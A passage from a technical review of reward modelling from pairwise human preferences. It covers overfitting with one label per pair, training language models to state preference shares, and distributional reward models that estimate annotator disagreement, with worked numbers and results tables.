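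### What happens to an isolated pair

The proofs concern the expected loss, but a developer can only minimise the loss on the labels collected. A single label sets the target probability to 1, as *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) points out. For a pair with nothing similar in the dataset, like the necklace pair taken alone, minimising the loss therefore pushes the reward gap towards infinity.

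*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example of how one label can distort the fitted rewards. Three responses have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Annotators compare the first response with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the third response has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. If it wins, its fitted reward rises without limit, and a language model trained on these rewards will favour one of the two worst responses. If it loses, the ranking is right, but the fitted Bradley-Terry model predicts that all annotators would prefer the first response to the third, when the true share is 73%.

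Zhu and colleagues prove that this can happen with large datasets too. For any number of comparisons above 500, they construct a three-response problem in which the fitted model has at least a 9% chance of an arbitrarily large expected loss. If the same responses keep recurring at fixed rates, the fitted rewards converge to the true ones as the dataset grows. But chat datasets grow mostly by adding new responses, so that guarantee doesn't help much.

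A common remedy is to penalise large reward gaps, but on an isolated pair the strength of the penalty then determines the predicted share. Suppose one annotator picks the short necklace answer, and the developer minimises −log σ(g) + (λ/2)g², where g is the reward gap and λ is the strength of the penalty. From the same single judgment, the predicted share preferring the short answer is 60% with λ = 1, 84% with λ = 0.1, and 97% with λ = 0.01.

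Shared features are a better restraint. If the reward depends on brevity through weights shared with thousands of other pairs, raising the gap on the necklace pair also shifts the reward toward the short answer on pairs where the annotator chose the long one, which increases the loss there. But a large neural network can also learn the peculiarities of each pair, and how far it does so depends on when training stops.

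According to Zhu and colleagues, Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward model's test loss could rise after one pass through the training data. The proofs above suggest that this happens because the labels are new to the model only during the first pass. In that pass, each training step lowers the expected loss on average, and that loss is lowest at the true share. On the second pass, the model can lower its training loss further by memorising which response won. A developer who wants to estimate shares therefore has good reason to stop early, even though the training loss is still falling.

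Zhu and colleagues propose moving the labels towards the model's own predictions after each training pass, so that a target of 1 might become a soft label of 0.8. This reduced overfitting in their simulations and in tests with neural networks. In their analysis of simple cases, the method learns the preference shares for pairs that annotators compared often and ignores pairs that they compared rarely. When annotators compared every pair only once, the soft labels can stop the model from becoming too confident, but they add no information about people's preferences, so the estimate for each pair still has to come from similar pairs.

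### Bradley-Terry with one comparison per response

Statisticians developed the Bradley-Terry model for contests in which the same players meet many times. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, ask whether the model makes sense when each response is compared only once. They contrast reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between answers from two anonymous language models. The Arena data they describe contain 1.7 million votes on 130 models, more than 26,000 per model. Estimating N scores from random comparisons takes on the order of N log N comparisons, and the Arena has far more than that.

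A preference dataset has N/2 comparisons for N responses, which is too few to estimate a separate reward for each response. That would take on the order of N log N comparisons. With 200,000 responses, the dataset has 100,000 comparisons, while N log N is about 2.4 million. Separate rewards would also give the developer no way to score a new response.

Sports analysts have the same problem with a team that has not played yet, so they predict its strength from features such as its line-up or budget. A reward model similarly predicts a response's reward from its embedding, a list of numbers that a language model uses to represent a text. In the simplest version, which dates from 1973, the reward is a weighted sum of the features, and fitting it amounts to logistic regression on the difference between two responses' features. The number of weights to estimate equals the number of features, however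 many responses there are.

Sun and colleagues extend this to neural networks. They prove that the predicted shares converge to the true ones as comparisons accumulate, if the true reward is a sufficiently smooth function of the embedding and training comes close to the lowest loss the network can reach. This formalizes the claim that similar pairs act as repeats.

Like the general rate for smooth relations, this guarantee weakens quickly as the number of dimensions grows. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound on the error is proportional to n^(−s/(s+d)), where n is the number of comparisons, d the number of dimensions and s a measure of smoothness. If s is 2 and the embedding has 1,000 dimensions, a hundred times more data lowers the bound by about 1%. The theorem therefore does little to explain why reward models learn something useful from real datasets, and a developer can't use it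 to check whether a particular set of predicted shares is accurate.

Estimating the reward gap is harder than estimating the share when nearly everyone prefers the same response. Raising a predicted share from 0.50 to 0.51 changes the gap by 0.04, but raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 changes the gap by 0.70. Sun and colleagues conclude that annotators should compare responses that are fairly close in reward.

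They also question whether developers need the share at all. To pick the best of several responses, a reward model only has to rank them correctly, and predicting calibrated probabilities as well is potentially harder. They propose training an ordinary classifier to predict whether a response will win and using its score as the reward.

That position is reasonable for picking the best of several responses, but RLHF also uses the size of the reward gap. Developers usually add a penalty, with weight β, for straying from the original language model. Ideal training then multiplies the odds of giving response A instead of B by e^(g/β), where g is the reward gap. If β is 1, a gap of 1.39 multiplies the odds by 4, and a gap of 4.6 multiplies them by 99. Two reward models with identical rankings can therefore produce very different chat assistants.

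### What the rewards mean if the annotator model is right

Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, gave an early account of what a reward model recovers from pooled labels. They assume that an annotator has an implicit distribution q over possible responses, which gives higher probability to better ones, and chooses A over B with probability

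q(A) / (q(A) + q(B))

This is the Bradley-Terry model with log q as the reward. If any two responses have some chance of being compared, minimising the expected log loss makes the predicted share equal the true share for every pair. The fitted rewards then satisfy r(A) − r(B) = log q(A) − log q(B) for all A and B, so r and log q differ by a constant. This means that e^r, though fitted only to binary choices, is proportional to the annotator's whole distribution q.

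In a simulation, they replaced responses with numbers between −10 and 10 and created a synthetic annotator that preferred numbers near −2.5 and 2.5. They drew 32,768 random pairs and recorded one choice for each. A small neural network trained on these choices reproduced both peaks of the distribution. Because the numbers came from a continuous range, practically no pair occurred twice, so the network could estimate a pair's preference share only by pooling choices from nearby pairs. This setup is about as favourable to pooling as possible, because the responses vary along one dimension, the preference is smooth and the annotator follows the assumed formula.

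The method failed when the data combined two annotators' choices. In the illustration, one annotator likes iced coffee, the other likes hot coffee, and the dataset does not record who made each choice. A model trained on the pooled choices learned to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither likes. Lukewarm coffee wins many of its comparisons because each annotator prefers it to the other's favourite.

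Dumoulin and colleagues found the same pattern in text. One synthetic annotator preferred sentences of up to 20 tokens (words or parts of words), and the other preferred sentences of 30 to 50. A language model trained on their mixed choices wrote medium-length sentences much more often than models of either annotator's taste did. When a single synthetic annotator liked both short and long sentences, the language model learned to write both.

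The estimated shares can also be wrong, because a mixture of people who each follow the Bradley-Terry model may not follow it as a group. Suppose half of a population has rewards of 8, 4 and 0 for responses A, B and C, and the other half has −2, −1 and 0. About 63% of choices favour A over B, and 63% favour B over C. If a single set of rewards produced these shares, the reward gap between A and C would be the sum of the other two gaps, and 74% of choices would favour A over C. The actual figure is 56%, so no Bradley-Terry model can fit all three shares, however many labels it is trained on.

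This failure comes from the formula, not from having one label per pair. A model that reads both responses together and can output any probability could fit 63%, 63% and 56%. Zhang and colleagues found a more basic weakness in real reward models, whose reward gaps do not track how much annotators disagree.

### Training a language model to state the share

*Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents the most direct test of pooling so far. It drops the Bradley-Terry formula. Instead, a language model reads a prompt and two responses, may write out some reasoning, and then writes the probability that a randomly chosen person would prefer the second response.

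Because the probability is a piece of text, one cannot adjust it directly by small steps as one can adjust a reward. Li and colleagues use reinforcement learning instead. For each pair, the model writes 32 answers, a program reads the number p in each, and the reward depends on how well p fits the single label y. The Brier reward is

1 − (p − y)²

and an answer with no readable number gets 0. The alternative is a log reward, equal to log p if the annotator preferred the second response and log(1 − p) otherwise. They keep p between 0.001 and 0.999 when computing it, so that one confident mistake cannot produce an infinite penalty.

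Suppose the model tries three values on a set of similar pairs where the true share is 0.70.

| Stated share | Reward if the label is 1 | Reward if the label is 0 | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.75 |

On any one pair with a label of 1, stating 0.9 pays better than stating 0.7. Over many such pairs, 0.7 wins.

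Li and colleagues prove that this holds in general. If P is the number the model writes and s is the probability that it writes a readable one, the expected Brier reward for a pair is

s × [1 − (E[P] − p*)² − Var(P) − p*(1 − p*)]

This is highest when the model always writes p* as a readable number. The log reward has the same optimum, except that it treats shares above 0.999 as 0.999 and shares below 0.001 as 0.001.

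The result assumes that the model can assign each pair its own number, and it concerns the average over all the labels a population might give. With only one label per pair, such a model could earn a perfect reward on its training data by outputting that label, 0 or 1, for every pair. In practice, it can't do this because it trains on each pair only once and has to rely on what it learned from other pairs.

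Li and colleagues train with GRPO, which raises a further problem. GRPO scores each answer relative to the other answers for the same pair and, in its usual form, divides these relative scores by their standard deviation. In the example above, this division would make the average scores −0.59 for stating 0.5, 0.22 for 0.7 and 0.36 for 0.9, so the overconfident answer would score highest. Labels of 0 should count heavily against a prediction of 0.9, but the division removes most of that extra weight. Li and colleagues do not say whether their version includes this step. If it does, their proof does not describe what their training optimises.

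Reinforcement learning is not essential to the idea. *Narrow Decision Models* describes a scheme in which a model picks option a with its own probability p_a and receives a reward of c_a − p_a, where c_a is 1 if the option was right and 0 if not. The average update is

Σ p_a (c_a − p_a) ∇log p_a = Σ (c_a − p_a) ∇p_a = −½ ∇ Σ (c_a − p_a)²

which is half the step that one would take by minimising the Brier score directly. For a model with a numerical output, reinforcement learning is thus a noisier route to the same place.

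### 50,000 single labels or 5,000 pairs with ten labels each

Li and colleagues also tested how best to divide a fixed number of judgments among response pairs. They took prompts from JudgeLM, a public collection of instructions with responses from 11 open language models. One dataset had 50,000 pairs with one label each, and the other had 5,000 pairs with ten labels each. They used the first for reinforcement learning and the second for supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce a target text, in this case one containing the average of the ten votes.

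The test set had 1,000 other pairs with ten votes each. For two small open models, the table gives the mean squared error between the model's predicted share and the ten-vote average, and how often its prediction matched the majority vote.

| Method | Training labels | Error, Gemma-2-9B | Agreement, Gemma-2-9B | Error, Qwen-2.5-7B | Agreement, Qwen-2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained model's token probabilities | None | 0.1162 | 80.7% | 0.1775 | 73.8% |
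| The same with temperature scaling | A held-out set | 0.0839 | 80.7% | 0.1173 | 74.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5,000 × 10 | 0.0972 | 83.1% | 0.1143 | 82.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning with reasoning | 5,000 × 10 | 0.1033 | 82.1% | 0.1033 | 81.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, log reward | 50,000 × 1 | 0.0934 | 85.5% | 0.1192 | 82.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, Brier reward | 50,000 × 1 | 0.0764 | 87.1% | 0.0893 | 85.8% |

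With the Brier reward, single labels gave the lowest error on both models. Li and colleagues conclude that having ten times as many prompts helps more than having a more precise target for each.

There is a good statistical reason to expect this. Suppose a developer spends N judgments on a group of similar pairs, with m judgments per pair, to learn the group's average share. The variance of the estimate is

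(m × Var(p*) + E[p*(1 − p*)]) / N

where Var(p*) is the variance of the true share from pair to pair. Repeating judgments never helps, and it hurts whenever the shares vary. If the average share is 0.70 and the variance is 0.04, ten labels per pair require 2.7 times as many judgments as single labels for the same precision. A judgment on a new pair tells the developer about both people and pairs, while a repeat tells them only about people.

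The errors are still large. A squared error of 0.0764 means that a typical prediction was about 28 points away from the ten-vote average. Imprecision in that average accounts for at most 0.025 of the squared error, so the typical distance from the true share was at least 23 points. This imprecision raises every method's expected error equally, so it does not bias the comparison.

### What else could explain the result

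Much of the improvement is possible without training a model to predict shares. Temperature scaling divides an untrained model's log odds by a single constant, chosen to fit held-out labels. On Gemma this lowered the error from 0.1162 to 0.0839, which was below the error from supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 pairs. It achieved about four fifths of the improvement from reinforcement learning on Gemma and about two thirds on Qwen. The untrained models' predictions already roughly indicated which pairs were close, but they were far too confident. Training on 50,000 labels clearly made the models better at picking the winner, which rescaling can hardly affect, but on Gemma it lowered the error in the share only a little more than temperature scaling did.

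The comparison also changes the training method along with the allocation of labels. Supervised fine-tuning treats numbers as text, so if the target is 0.8, it penalises probability placed on 0.7 as much as probability placed on 0.1. The Brier reward penalises an answer of 0.1 far more than an answer of 0.7. Some of the advantage of 50,000 single labels may therefore come from a loss better suited to estimating shares.

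The choice of reward affected the error almost as much as the choice of allocation. On Gemma, replacing the log reward with the Brier reward lowered the error by 0.0170, while the gap between the Brier reward and supervised fine-tuning was 0.0208. On Qwen, the log reward did slightly worse than supervised fine-tuning, even though it was trained on the 50,000 pairs. Both rewards are proper and have the same optimum, so there is no theoretical reason to expect such a difference. Li and colleagues suggest that the log reward's heavy penalties make training unstable.

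Another experiment partly separates the two factors. They trained Qwen with the Brier reward on the 5,000 pairs with ten labels each, and it did worse than the model trained on 50,000 single labels. This supports the claim about variety, but for this run they report only agreement and a calibration measure, not the error in the predicted share. A single pass through 5,000 pairs also takes a tenth as many training steps, and they do not say whether they compensated for this.

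Li and colleagues do not report a more informative comparison, with a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same 50,000 labels. This is the natural baseline because ordinary reward models already minimise a proper scoring rule on single labels. Without it, we can't tell whether stating a probability in words improves on what most developers already do. Stating probabilities in words has at least one disadvantage. A Bradley-Terry model's predictions for A over B and B over A always add up to 1, whereas the sums for the trained Gemma and Qwen models were off by about 10 points on average.

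The most serious limitation is that all the training and test labels came from a Google language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, rather than from people. Each label was generated with a randomly chosen persona. An "everyday user" accounted for about 40% of the labels, and six specialists, including a champion of concision and a seeker of depth, accounted for about 10% each. The personas were drawn from the same seven for every pair, so similar pairs probably have similar preference shares, as pooling requires. Human preferences may be less regular, and the experiment doesn't measure how much less.

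Li and colleagues ran two checks against human judgments. PandaLM is a set of 1,000 comparisons that three experts each judged. The Gemma model trained with the Brier reward agreed with the experts' majority on 73.2% of them, compared with 68.6% for supervised fine-tuning and 72.5% for fine-tuning with reasoning. But a model can pick the majority's favourite whether it states a share of 51% or 99%, so agreement is weak evidence that the share is accurate.

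The other check used 900 prompts from Chatbot Arena on which people had compared two versions of Gemma. The older version won 43.4% of the human votes, and the closest prediction from a trained model was about 7 points too low. This check does test a share, but only the average over all 900 prompts, so a model that predicted 43.4% for every pair would have scored perfectly.

### Evidence from human labels

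Apparently no one has yet replicated the budget comparison with human judgments of response pairs. The closest recent work, Kohli's *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026), is on a different task. It used 3,113 pairs of sentences. For each pair, 100 people judged whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli trained the same small language model on either the majority label or the full distribution of votes, and tested it on sentences left out of training.

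Training on the full distribution reduced the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the predictions and the human votes from 0.226 to 0.136, and raised the correlation between the model's uncertainty and human disagreement from 0.49 to 0.64. Kohli then tried label smoothing, which makes every target less certain by the same amount and requires no extra annotation. Smoothing reduced the divergence to 0.175 at best, but the correlation never rose above 0.49. Like temperature scaling, smoothing can correct a model's overall confidence, but it doesn't identify the items people disagree on.

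Kohli's model trained on majority labels had the best calibration error when the majority vote counted as the truth, even though its predictions were further from the human distribution. A model that correctly predicts a 62% share looks underconfident under that measure. Li and colleagues measured calibration the same way, after dropping ties, so their calibration results do not show which method estimates shares best.

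Kohli's results don't test whether repeated judgments are better than pooling single ones. Both conditions used the same number of sentence pairs, so the model trained on full distributions had a hundred votes per item without having to train on fewer items. The baseline was also trained on the majority of 100 votes, not one person's vote. For estimating shares, a single vote can be a better training target than that majority. If 60% of people choose the same answer on each of many similar items, the majority labels are all identical, and a model trained on them will predict 100%. A model trained on one randomly chosen vote per item would learn to predict 60%.

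## Modelling the reward itself as a distribution

A reward model could predict every preference share correctly without distinguishing indifference from strong disagreement. For example, two response pairs might both split 50/50. In one, the responses are close paraphrases, and annotators choose almost at random. In the other, one response answers a borderline request and the other refuses it; half of the population strongly prefers the answer, and half strongly prefers the refusal. The Bradley-Terry model gives both pairs a reward gap of 0. A developer can ignore the choice between the paraphrases, but either response to the borderline request will displease half of the users.

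Predicting a range of rewards for each response would distinguish the two pairs. Both paraphrases would have a narrow range around the same value. The answer to the borderline request would have a wide range, because some people would rate it high for being useful and others would rate it low for being harmful.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell developed this approach in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) to deal with what they call hidden context, which is anything that affects annotators' choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as an annotator's income. They imagine a chatbot for college applicants whose users mostly come from wealthy families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on these users' choices teaches the chatbot to stop mentioning the grants. This slightly improves the answers for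 most users, but poorer students lose information they need to pay for college.

They prove that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to such data ranks responses by their average win rate against all the others, if annotators compare every pair of responses equally often. This rule, which voting theorists call the Borda count, can contradict both the average reward and the majority. In one of their examples, response A is worth 10 to 60% of people and 0 to the rest, response B is worth 3 to 90% of people and 1 to the rest, and response C is worth 2 to everyone. A has the highest average reward, and 60% of people prefer it to each of the others. But the Bradley-Terry model ranks B first, because 90% of people prefer B to C. A distribution for each response would at least show that people disagree far more about A than about B.

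### Distributional preference learning

The mean-variance form of the method replaces the reward model's single output with two, an average reward μ and a standard deviation s. It assumes that a random person's reward for response A is a draw from a normal distribution with average μ_A and standard deviation s_A, that their reward for B is an independent draw from B's distribution, and that they choose the response with the higher reward. The difference between two independent normal draws is also normal, with average μ_A − μ_B and variance s_A² + s_B². The probability that A wins is therefore

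P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Training again minimises the log loss. The main change from the Bradley-Terry model is the denominator, the combined spread, which makes a given gap count for less when opinions vary widely.

Suppose the short necklace answer has an average reward of 3.2 and a standard deviation of 0.6, while the long one has an average reward of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The combined spread is 1.6, and Φ(0.2 / 1.6) is 0.55, which matches the 55/45 split.

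A normal distribution has only one peak, so it is a poor description of a response that people either love or hate. The categorical form allows several peaks. It fixes ten evenly spaced reward levels, and the network outputs a probability for each. The chance that A wins is then a sum over all combinations of levels:

P(A preferred to B) = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ(A) pⱼ(B) × (1 if i > j, ½ if i = j, 0 if i < j)

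If A has half its probability at the highest level and half at the lowest, while B has all its probability between those levels, the predicted share is 50%. It is also 50% if both responses have all their probability at the same level.

The spread of the reward distribution is supposed to represent differences between people, or between criteria for judging a response, not the model's uncertainty from limited data. With unlimited data, the spread should settle at a fixed width rather than shrink to zero.

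### How binary choices can reveal a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a model can learn a spread from records of which response won, using a simulation where the responses are numbers between 0 and 1. Everyone values a number below 0.8 at its own size. From 0.8 upwards, half of the people value a number at twice its size and the other half value it at zero. Trained on binary choices, their models gave wide distributions to the numbers above 0.8 and narrow ones to the rest.

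A reward model can estimate the width of a response's reward distribution from how the response's win rate varies across opponents. The number 0.5 beats almost every number below it and loses to most numbers above it, while 0.9 wins about half of its comparisons whether the opponent is 0.1 or 0.7. Only a wide distribution fits a win rate that barely depends on the opponent. In chat data, most responses are compared with only one other response, so the model has to pool comparisons across similar responses to find this pattern.

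Their test on chat data used Anthropic's comparisons, in which some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The two groups had seen very different prompts, so a model could guess the criterion from the prompt. To hide it, the researchers had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, judge a random half of the pairs again by the opposite criterion. They then measured how much of the variation in rewards came from the responses themselves:

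r² = Var(μ) / (Var(μ) + average of s²)

A lower r² means that hidden context accounts for more of the variation.

| Training labels | r², mean-variance form | r², categorical form |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both, with the criterion hidden | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both forms had their lowest r² on the mixed data, as the theory predicts. This is encouraging for single-label datasets, because the mixture did not depend on several people judging the same pair. But r² would also fall if the labels had become noisier. Models trained on one criterion also made two passes through their data, while those trained on the mixed data made one. A second pass can make a reward model overconfident, which might explain part of the difference in r². The values also depend heavily on the form of the distribution. On the same helpfulness labels, hidden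 context appears to explain 11% of the variation in one form and 37% in the other.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts that trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful response above the safe one on 25.1% of jailbreak prompts. They then scored each response by a pessimistic estimate, the value that only 1% of its distribution falls below. For a normal distribution this is μ − 2.33s, so it penalises responses that people might judge very differently. This reduced the rate of preferring harmful responses to 20.3% with the mean-variance form and 13.4% with the categorical form. Scoring by the average reward gave 30.5% and 32.1%, so the improvement came from taking the spread into account. Accuracy on helpfulness was about 66% with the pessimistic scores, compared with 68.2% for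 the ordinary model.

### One share fits many distributions

These results show that a learned spread can be useful, but not that it has the right size. Suppose 69% of people prefer response A to response B. An average reward gap of 0.5 with a combined spread of 1 gives Φ(0.5) = 0.69. A gap of 2 with a combined spread of 4 gives the same share. In the first case most people see a modest difference between the responses, while in the second many feel strongly, in both directions. Binary choices between A and B can't distinguish these cases, however many are collected.

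Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, state the general problem as a proposition. Adding the same constant to every average reward, or multiplying every average and standard deviation by the same positive number, leaves all predicted shares unchanged.

The ambiguity in the proposition is fairly harmless, like the choice between metres and feet. If one response has twice the spread of another, it still does after the multiplication. A more serious problem is that annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, so one can multiply the averages and spreads by a different number for each prompt without changing any predicted share. Even with unlimited binary choices, we therefore cannot tell whether opinions vary more widely about the answers to one prompt than about the answers to another. A developer needs to know this to find divisive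 pairs across a dataset.

If each prompt has only one pair, the data are less informative still. The predicted share depends only on the ratio of the gap to the combined spread, so the pair cannot show which response is the divisive one. A trained network outputs a definite spread for each response, but that spread depends on which responses it represents as similar across prompts. The problem of scale affects the jailbreak result less, because multiplying all of a prompt's rewards by the same number does not change which response has the higher pessimistic score.

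The assumption that rewards follow a normal distribution creates another problem. In the divided population described earlier, 63% of choices favour A over B, 63% favour B over C, and only 56% favour A over C. Neither the Bradley-Terry model nor the mean-variance form can fit these shares. In the mean-variance form, the combined spread of A and C is never larger than the sum of the other two combined spreads, so if the predicted shares for A over B and B over C are both 63%, the predicted share for A over C must be at least 63%.

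### Fixing the scale with quality thresholds

Fang and colleagues resolve the ambiguity by adding two "anchor labels" to each response, which tie its reward to fixed points on the scale. One label records whether the reward reaches a low threshold τ₁, and the other whether it reaches a high threshold τ₂. Together they amount to a rating of bad, normal or good.

If q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities that a response reaches each threshold, the normal distribution implies

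q₁ = Φ((μ − τ₁) / s) and q₂ = Φ((μ − τ₂) / s)

These are two equations with two unknowns. Writing z₁ and z₂ for the values at which Φ equals q₁ and q₂, the solution is

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + s × z₁

For the earlier pair with a share of 69%, we assume that the two responses have equal spreads, B averages 0, and the thresholds are −1 and 1. If the combined spread is 1, about 92% of people would put B above the low threshold and 8% above the high one. If it is 4, the figures are 64% and 36%. The binary choices are the same in both cases, but the ratings clearly differ. With 64% and 36%, z₁ and z₂ are about 0.36 and −0.36, which gives a standard deviation of about 2.8 for each response and a combined spread of 4.

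They also prove that the estimated averages and spreads converge to the true ones as both kinds of data accumulate, if the true values vary smoothly with the network's representation of the text. The smaller of the two datasets limits how fast the estimates converge. Convergence also slows sharply as the number of dimensions grows, as it does in the guarantees for ordinary pooling.

The proof requires anchor labels that reflect the same differences between people as the pairwise choices do. In the experiments, however, the anchor labels came from other models. One version took scores from Skywork, an existing reward model, and placed the thresholds at fixed quantiles of those scores. The others used scores from two DeepSeek language models, which rated each response on several aspects of quality.

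A model that gives each response one fixed score does not reproduce the disagreement in a population. If Skywork scores an essay just above the high threshold, the essay's anchor label is "good", even if half of all readers would call it bad. If a network predicted Skywork's scores perfectly, they would give it no evidence of spread. The spread a network learns from these labels therefore partly measures how hard the scores are to predict from the text. Fang and colleagues note that human annotators could rate the responses instead, which would match the theory better.

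### What the anchors improve

The team trained Llama models on four datasets with several votes per pair and used the vote shares as soft labels. They tested the models on RewardBench, a collection of pairs with a designated better response, and on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences. The table gives results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with anchor labels from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A lower Brier score is better.

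| Training data | Method | RewardBench accuracy | RewardBench Brier score | PPE-P accuracy | PPE-P Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MultiPref | Bradley-Terry | 71.7% | 0.209 | 59.3% | 0.236 |
| MultiPref | Mean-variance | 73.2% | 0.201 | 57.7% | 0.242 |
| MultiPref | Mean-variance with anchors | 80.4% | 0.167 | 58.2% | 0.239 |
| HelpSteer3 | Bradley-Terry | 79.4% | 0.169 | 60.9% | 0.267 |
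| HelpSteer3 | Mean-variance | 78.7% | 0.168 | 60.3% | 0.264 |
| HelpSteer3 | Mean-variance with anchors | 83.8% | 0.141 | 61.4% | 0.246 |

Predicting a spread without anchors made little difference. Adding anchors raised accuracy by 5 to 7 points on RewardBench but by at most about 1 point on PPE-P. When all three models were trained on MultiPref, the ordinary Bradley-Terry model still did best on PPE-P.

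The gains on RewardBench don't show that fixing the scale helped, because anchor labels from a capable model also teach the reward model which responses are good, and none of the baselines used them. A Bradley-Terry model with the same labels as extra training data would be a fairer comparison.

Fang and colleagues also used their reward models to train a small language model and to pick the best of several responses. The anchored versions did better than the baselines on both tasks, and picking responses by a pessimistic estimate worked better than picking them by the average. However, another reward model scored the results, so these tests are weak evidence of what people would prefer. Their main experiments on real data do not test whether annotators disagree most about the responses with the largest predicted spreads.

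### Can a reward model detect diverging pairs?

Zhang and colleagues ran that test on MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct separately on each dataset and evaluated them on 500 held-out pairs. For each method, they measured how accurately it predicted individual annotators' choices and how well it detected pairs on which annotators significantly preferred opposite responses.

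The detection measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen diverging pair gets a higher disagreement score than a randomly chosen pair without such divergence. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. For single-reward models, a smaller reward gap counted as a sign of disagreement. For mean-variance models, the disagreement score was

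λ(s_A + s_B) − |μ_A − μ_B|

so that wide spreads raise the score and a large gap lowers it. They chose the weight λ on a separate set of 500 pairs.

The binary mean-variance model in the table below uses Siththaranjan and colleagues' loss, which needs only a winner for each judgment. The graded version is Zhang and colleagues' own method. The classifier predicts how annotators distribute their 1 to 5 scores for a response, and its disagreement score is based on the predicted chance of both a 1 and a 5.

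| Method | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.678 | 0.489 |
| Mean-variance, binary choices | 0.533 | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.573 |
| Mean-variance, graded choices | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Classifier of 1 to 5 scores | – | – | 0.659 | 0.648 |

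The Bradley-Terry models did slightly worse than guessing, even when they trained on every annotator's label. One likely reason is that small reward gaps also occur when annotators agree that two responses are about equally good. A model that predicted HelpSteer2 scores directly had the same weakness. Its average gap on pairs where annotators significantly preferred opposite responses was 1.34, which is closer to the 1.57 on pairs where they agreed on a winner than to the 0.86 on agreed ties.

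The binary mean-variance model detected diverging pairs slightly better than chance, but its accuracy on MultiPref was only 0.533, which is also close to chance. The method does not seem to be inherently inaccurate, because Siththaranjan and colleagues found that the same loss function predicted helpfulness choices in Anthropic's comparisons as accurately as ordinary training did. The low figure may instead reflect a difficulty in training on these particular datasets.

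Even the better detection on MultiPref is uncertain. Only about 11% of its pairs diverge in this strict sense, so a test set of 500 would contain about 55 of them, and an AUROC near 0.5 would have a standard error of about 0.04. Guessing could therefore produce the score of 0.549. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model's AUROC of 0.438 on MultiPref also becomes 0.562, about as good as the binary mean-variance model's, if the rule is reversed so that a large gap signals disagreement. A developer with labelled pairs for choosing λ could also use them to choose the direction of the rule. On HelpSteer2, reversing the rule gives only 0.511, so the spread does appear to add something there.

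The graded mean-variance model is more convincing on MultiPref, with an AUROC of 0.615 and no loss of accuracy. The classifier's 0.648 on HelpSteer2 is better still, but neither figure is high. Given one diverging pair and one other pair, the graded model would pick out the diverging one about 62% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues also ran their classifier on WildBench, a benchmark of requests from real users, and inspected the 50 prompts with the highest predicted disagreement. For 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and 8 were underspecified. Both are plausible causes of disagreement, but the check doesn't include a comparison with prompts that had low predicted disagreement.

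### Why graded choices help

The graded method assumes that an annotator reports a tie when the difference between their two rewards is below 0.5, a slight preference when it is between 0.5 and 1.5, and a significant preference when it is above 1.5. These fixed boundaries set the scale, much as the anchor thresholds do. The following table applies them to the two explanations of a 69% share.

| Annotator's judgment | Gap 0.5, combined spread 1 | Gap 2, combined spread 4 |
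| --- | --- | --- |
| Significantly prefers A | 16% | 55% |
| Slightly prefers A | 34% | 10% |
| Tie | 34% | 9% |
| Slightly prefers B | 14% | 8% |
| Significantly prefers B | 2% | 19% |

Graded choices can distinguish these cases, unlike binary ones, because the second case has far more preferences marked "significant" in both directions. This relies on annotators using the grades in roughly the same way. If some annotators mark every preference as significant, the model will overestimate the spread.

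Zhang and colleagues made several other changes at the same time. Their model learns from ties, which the binary loss ignores. It also allows a person's rewards for the two responses to be correlated, since people usually judge similar responses similarly. Zhang and colleagues estimate this correlation from the fraction of annotators who called the pair a tie. The improvement from 0.549 to 0.615 reflects all the changes together, and the main results do not show how much each contributed.

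### What this means for single-label data

None of these results comes from data with one label per pair. The Bradley-Terry and binary mean-variance models need only the preferred response from each judgement, but Zhang and colleagues trained them on all the annotators' choices, about four per pair in MultiPref. The relevant test would keep one randomly chosen label for each training pair and leave the test pairs unchanged, but neither their main experiments nor those in the other studies discussed here include it.

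The binary loss treats each choice as a separate training example, so it would run unmodified on a quarter of the labels. The graded method compares its predictions with the distribution of annotators' judgments. In its standard form, this trains the model in the same way as scoring each judgment separately and averaging the scores, so the method could also learn from one graded judgment per pair. Only the estimate of the correlation requires several annotators, and a developer could leave it out or assume a value for it. Choosing λ is harder, because it requires some pairs known to be divisive.

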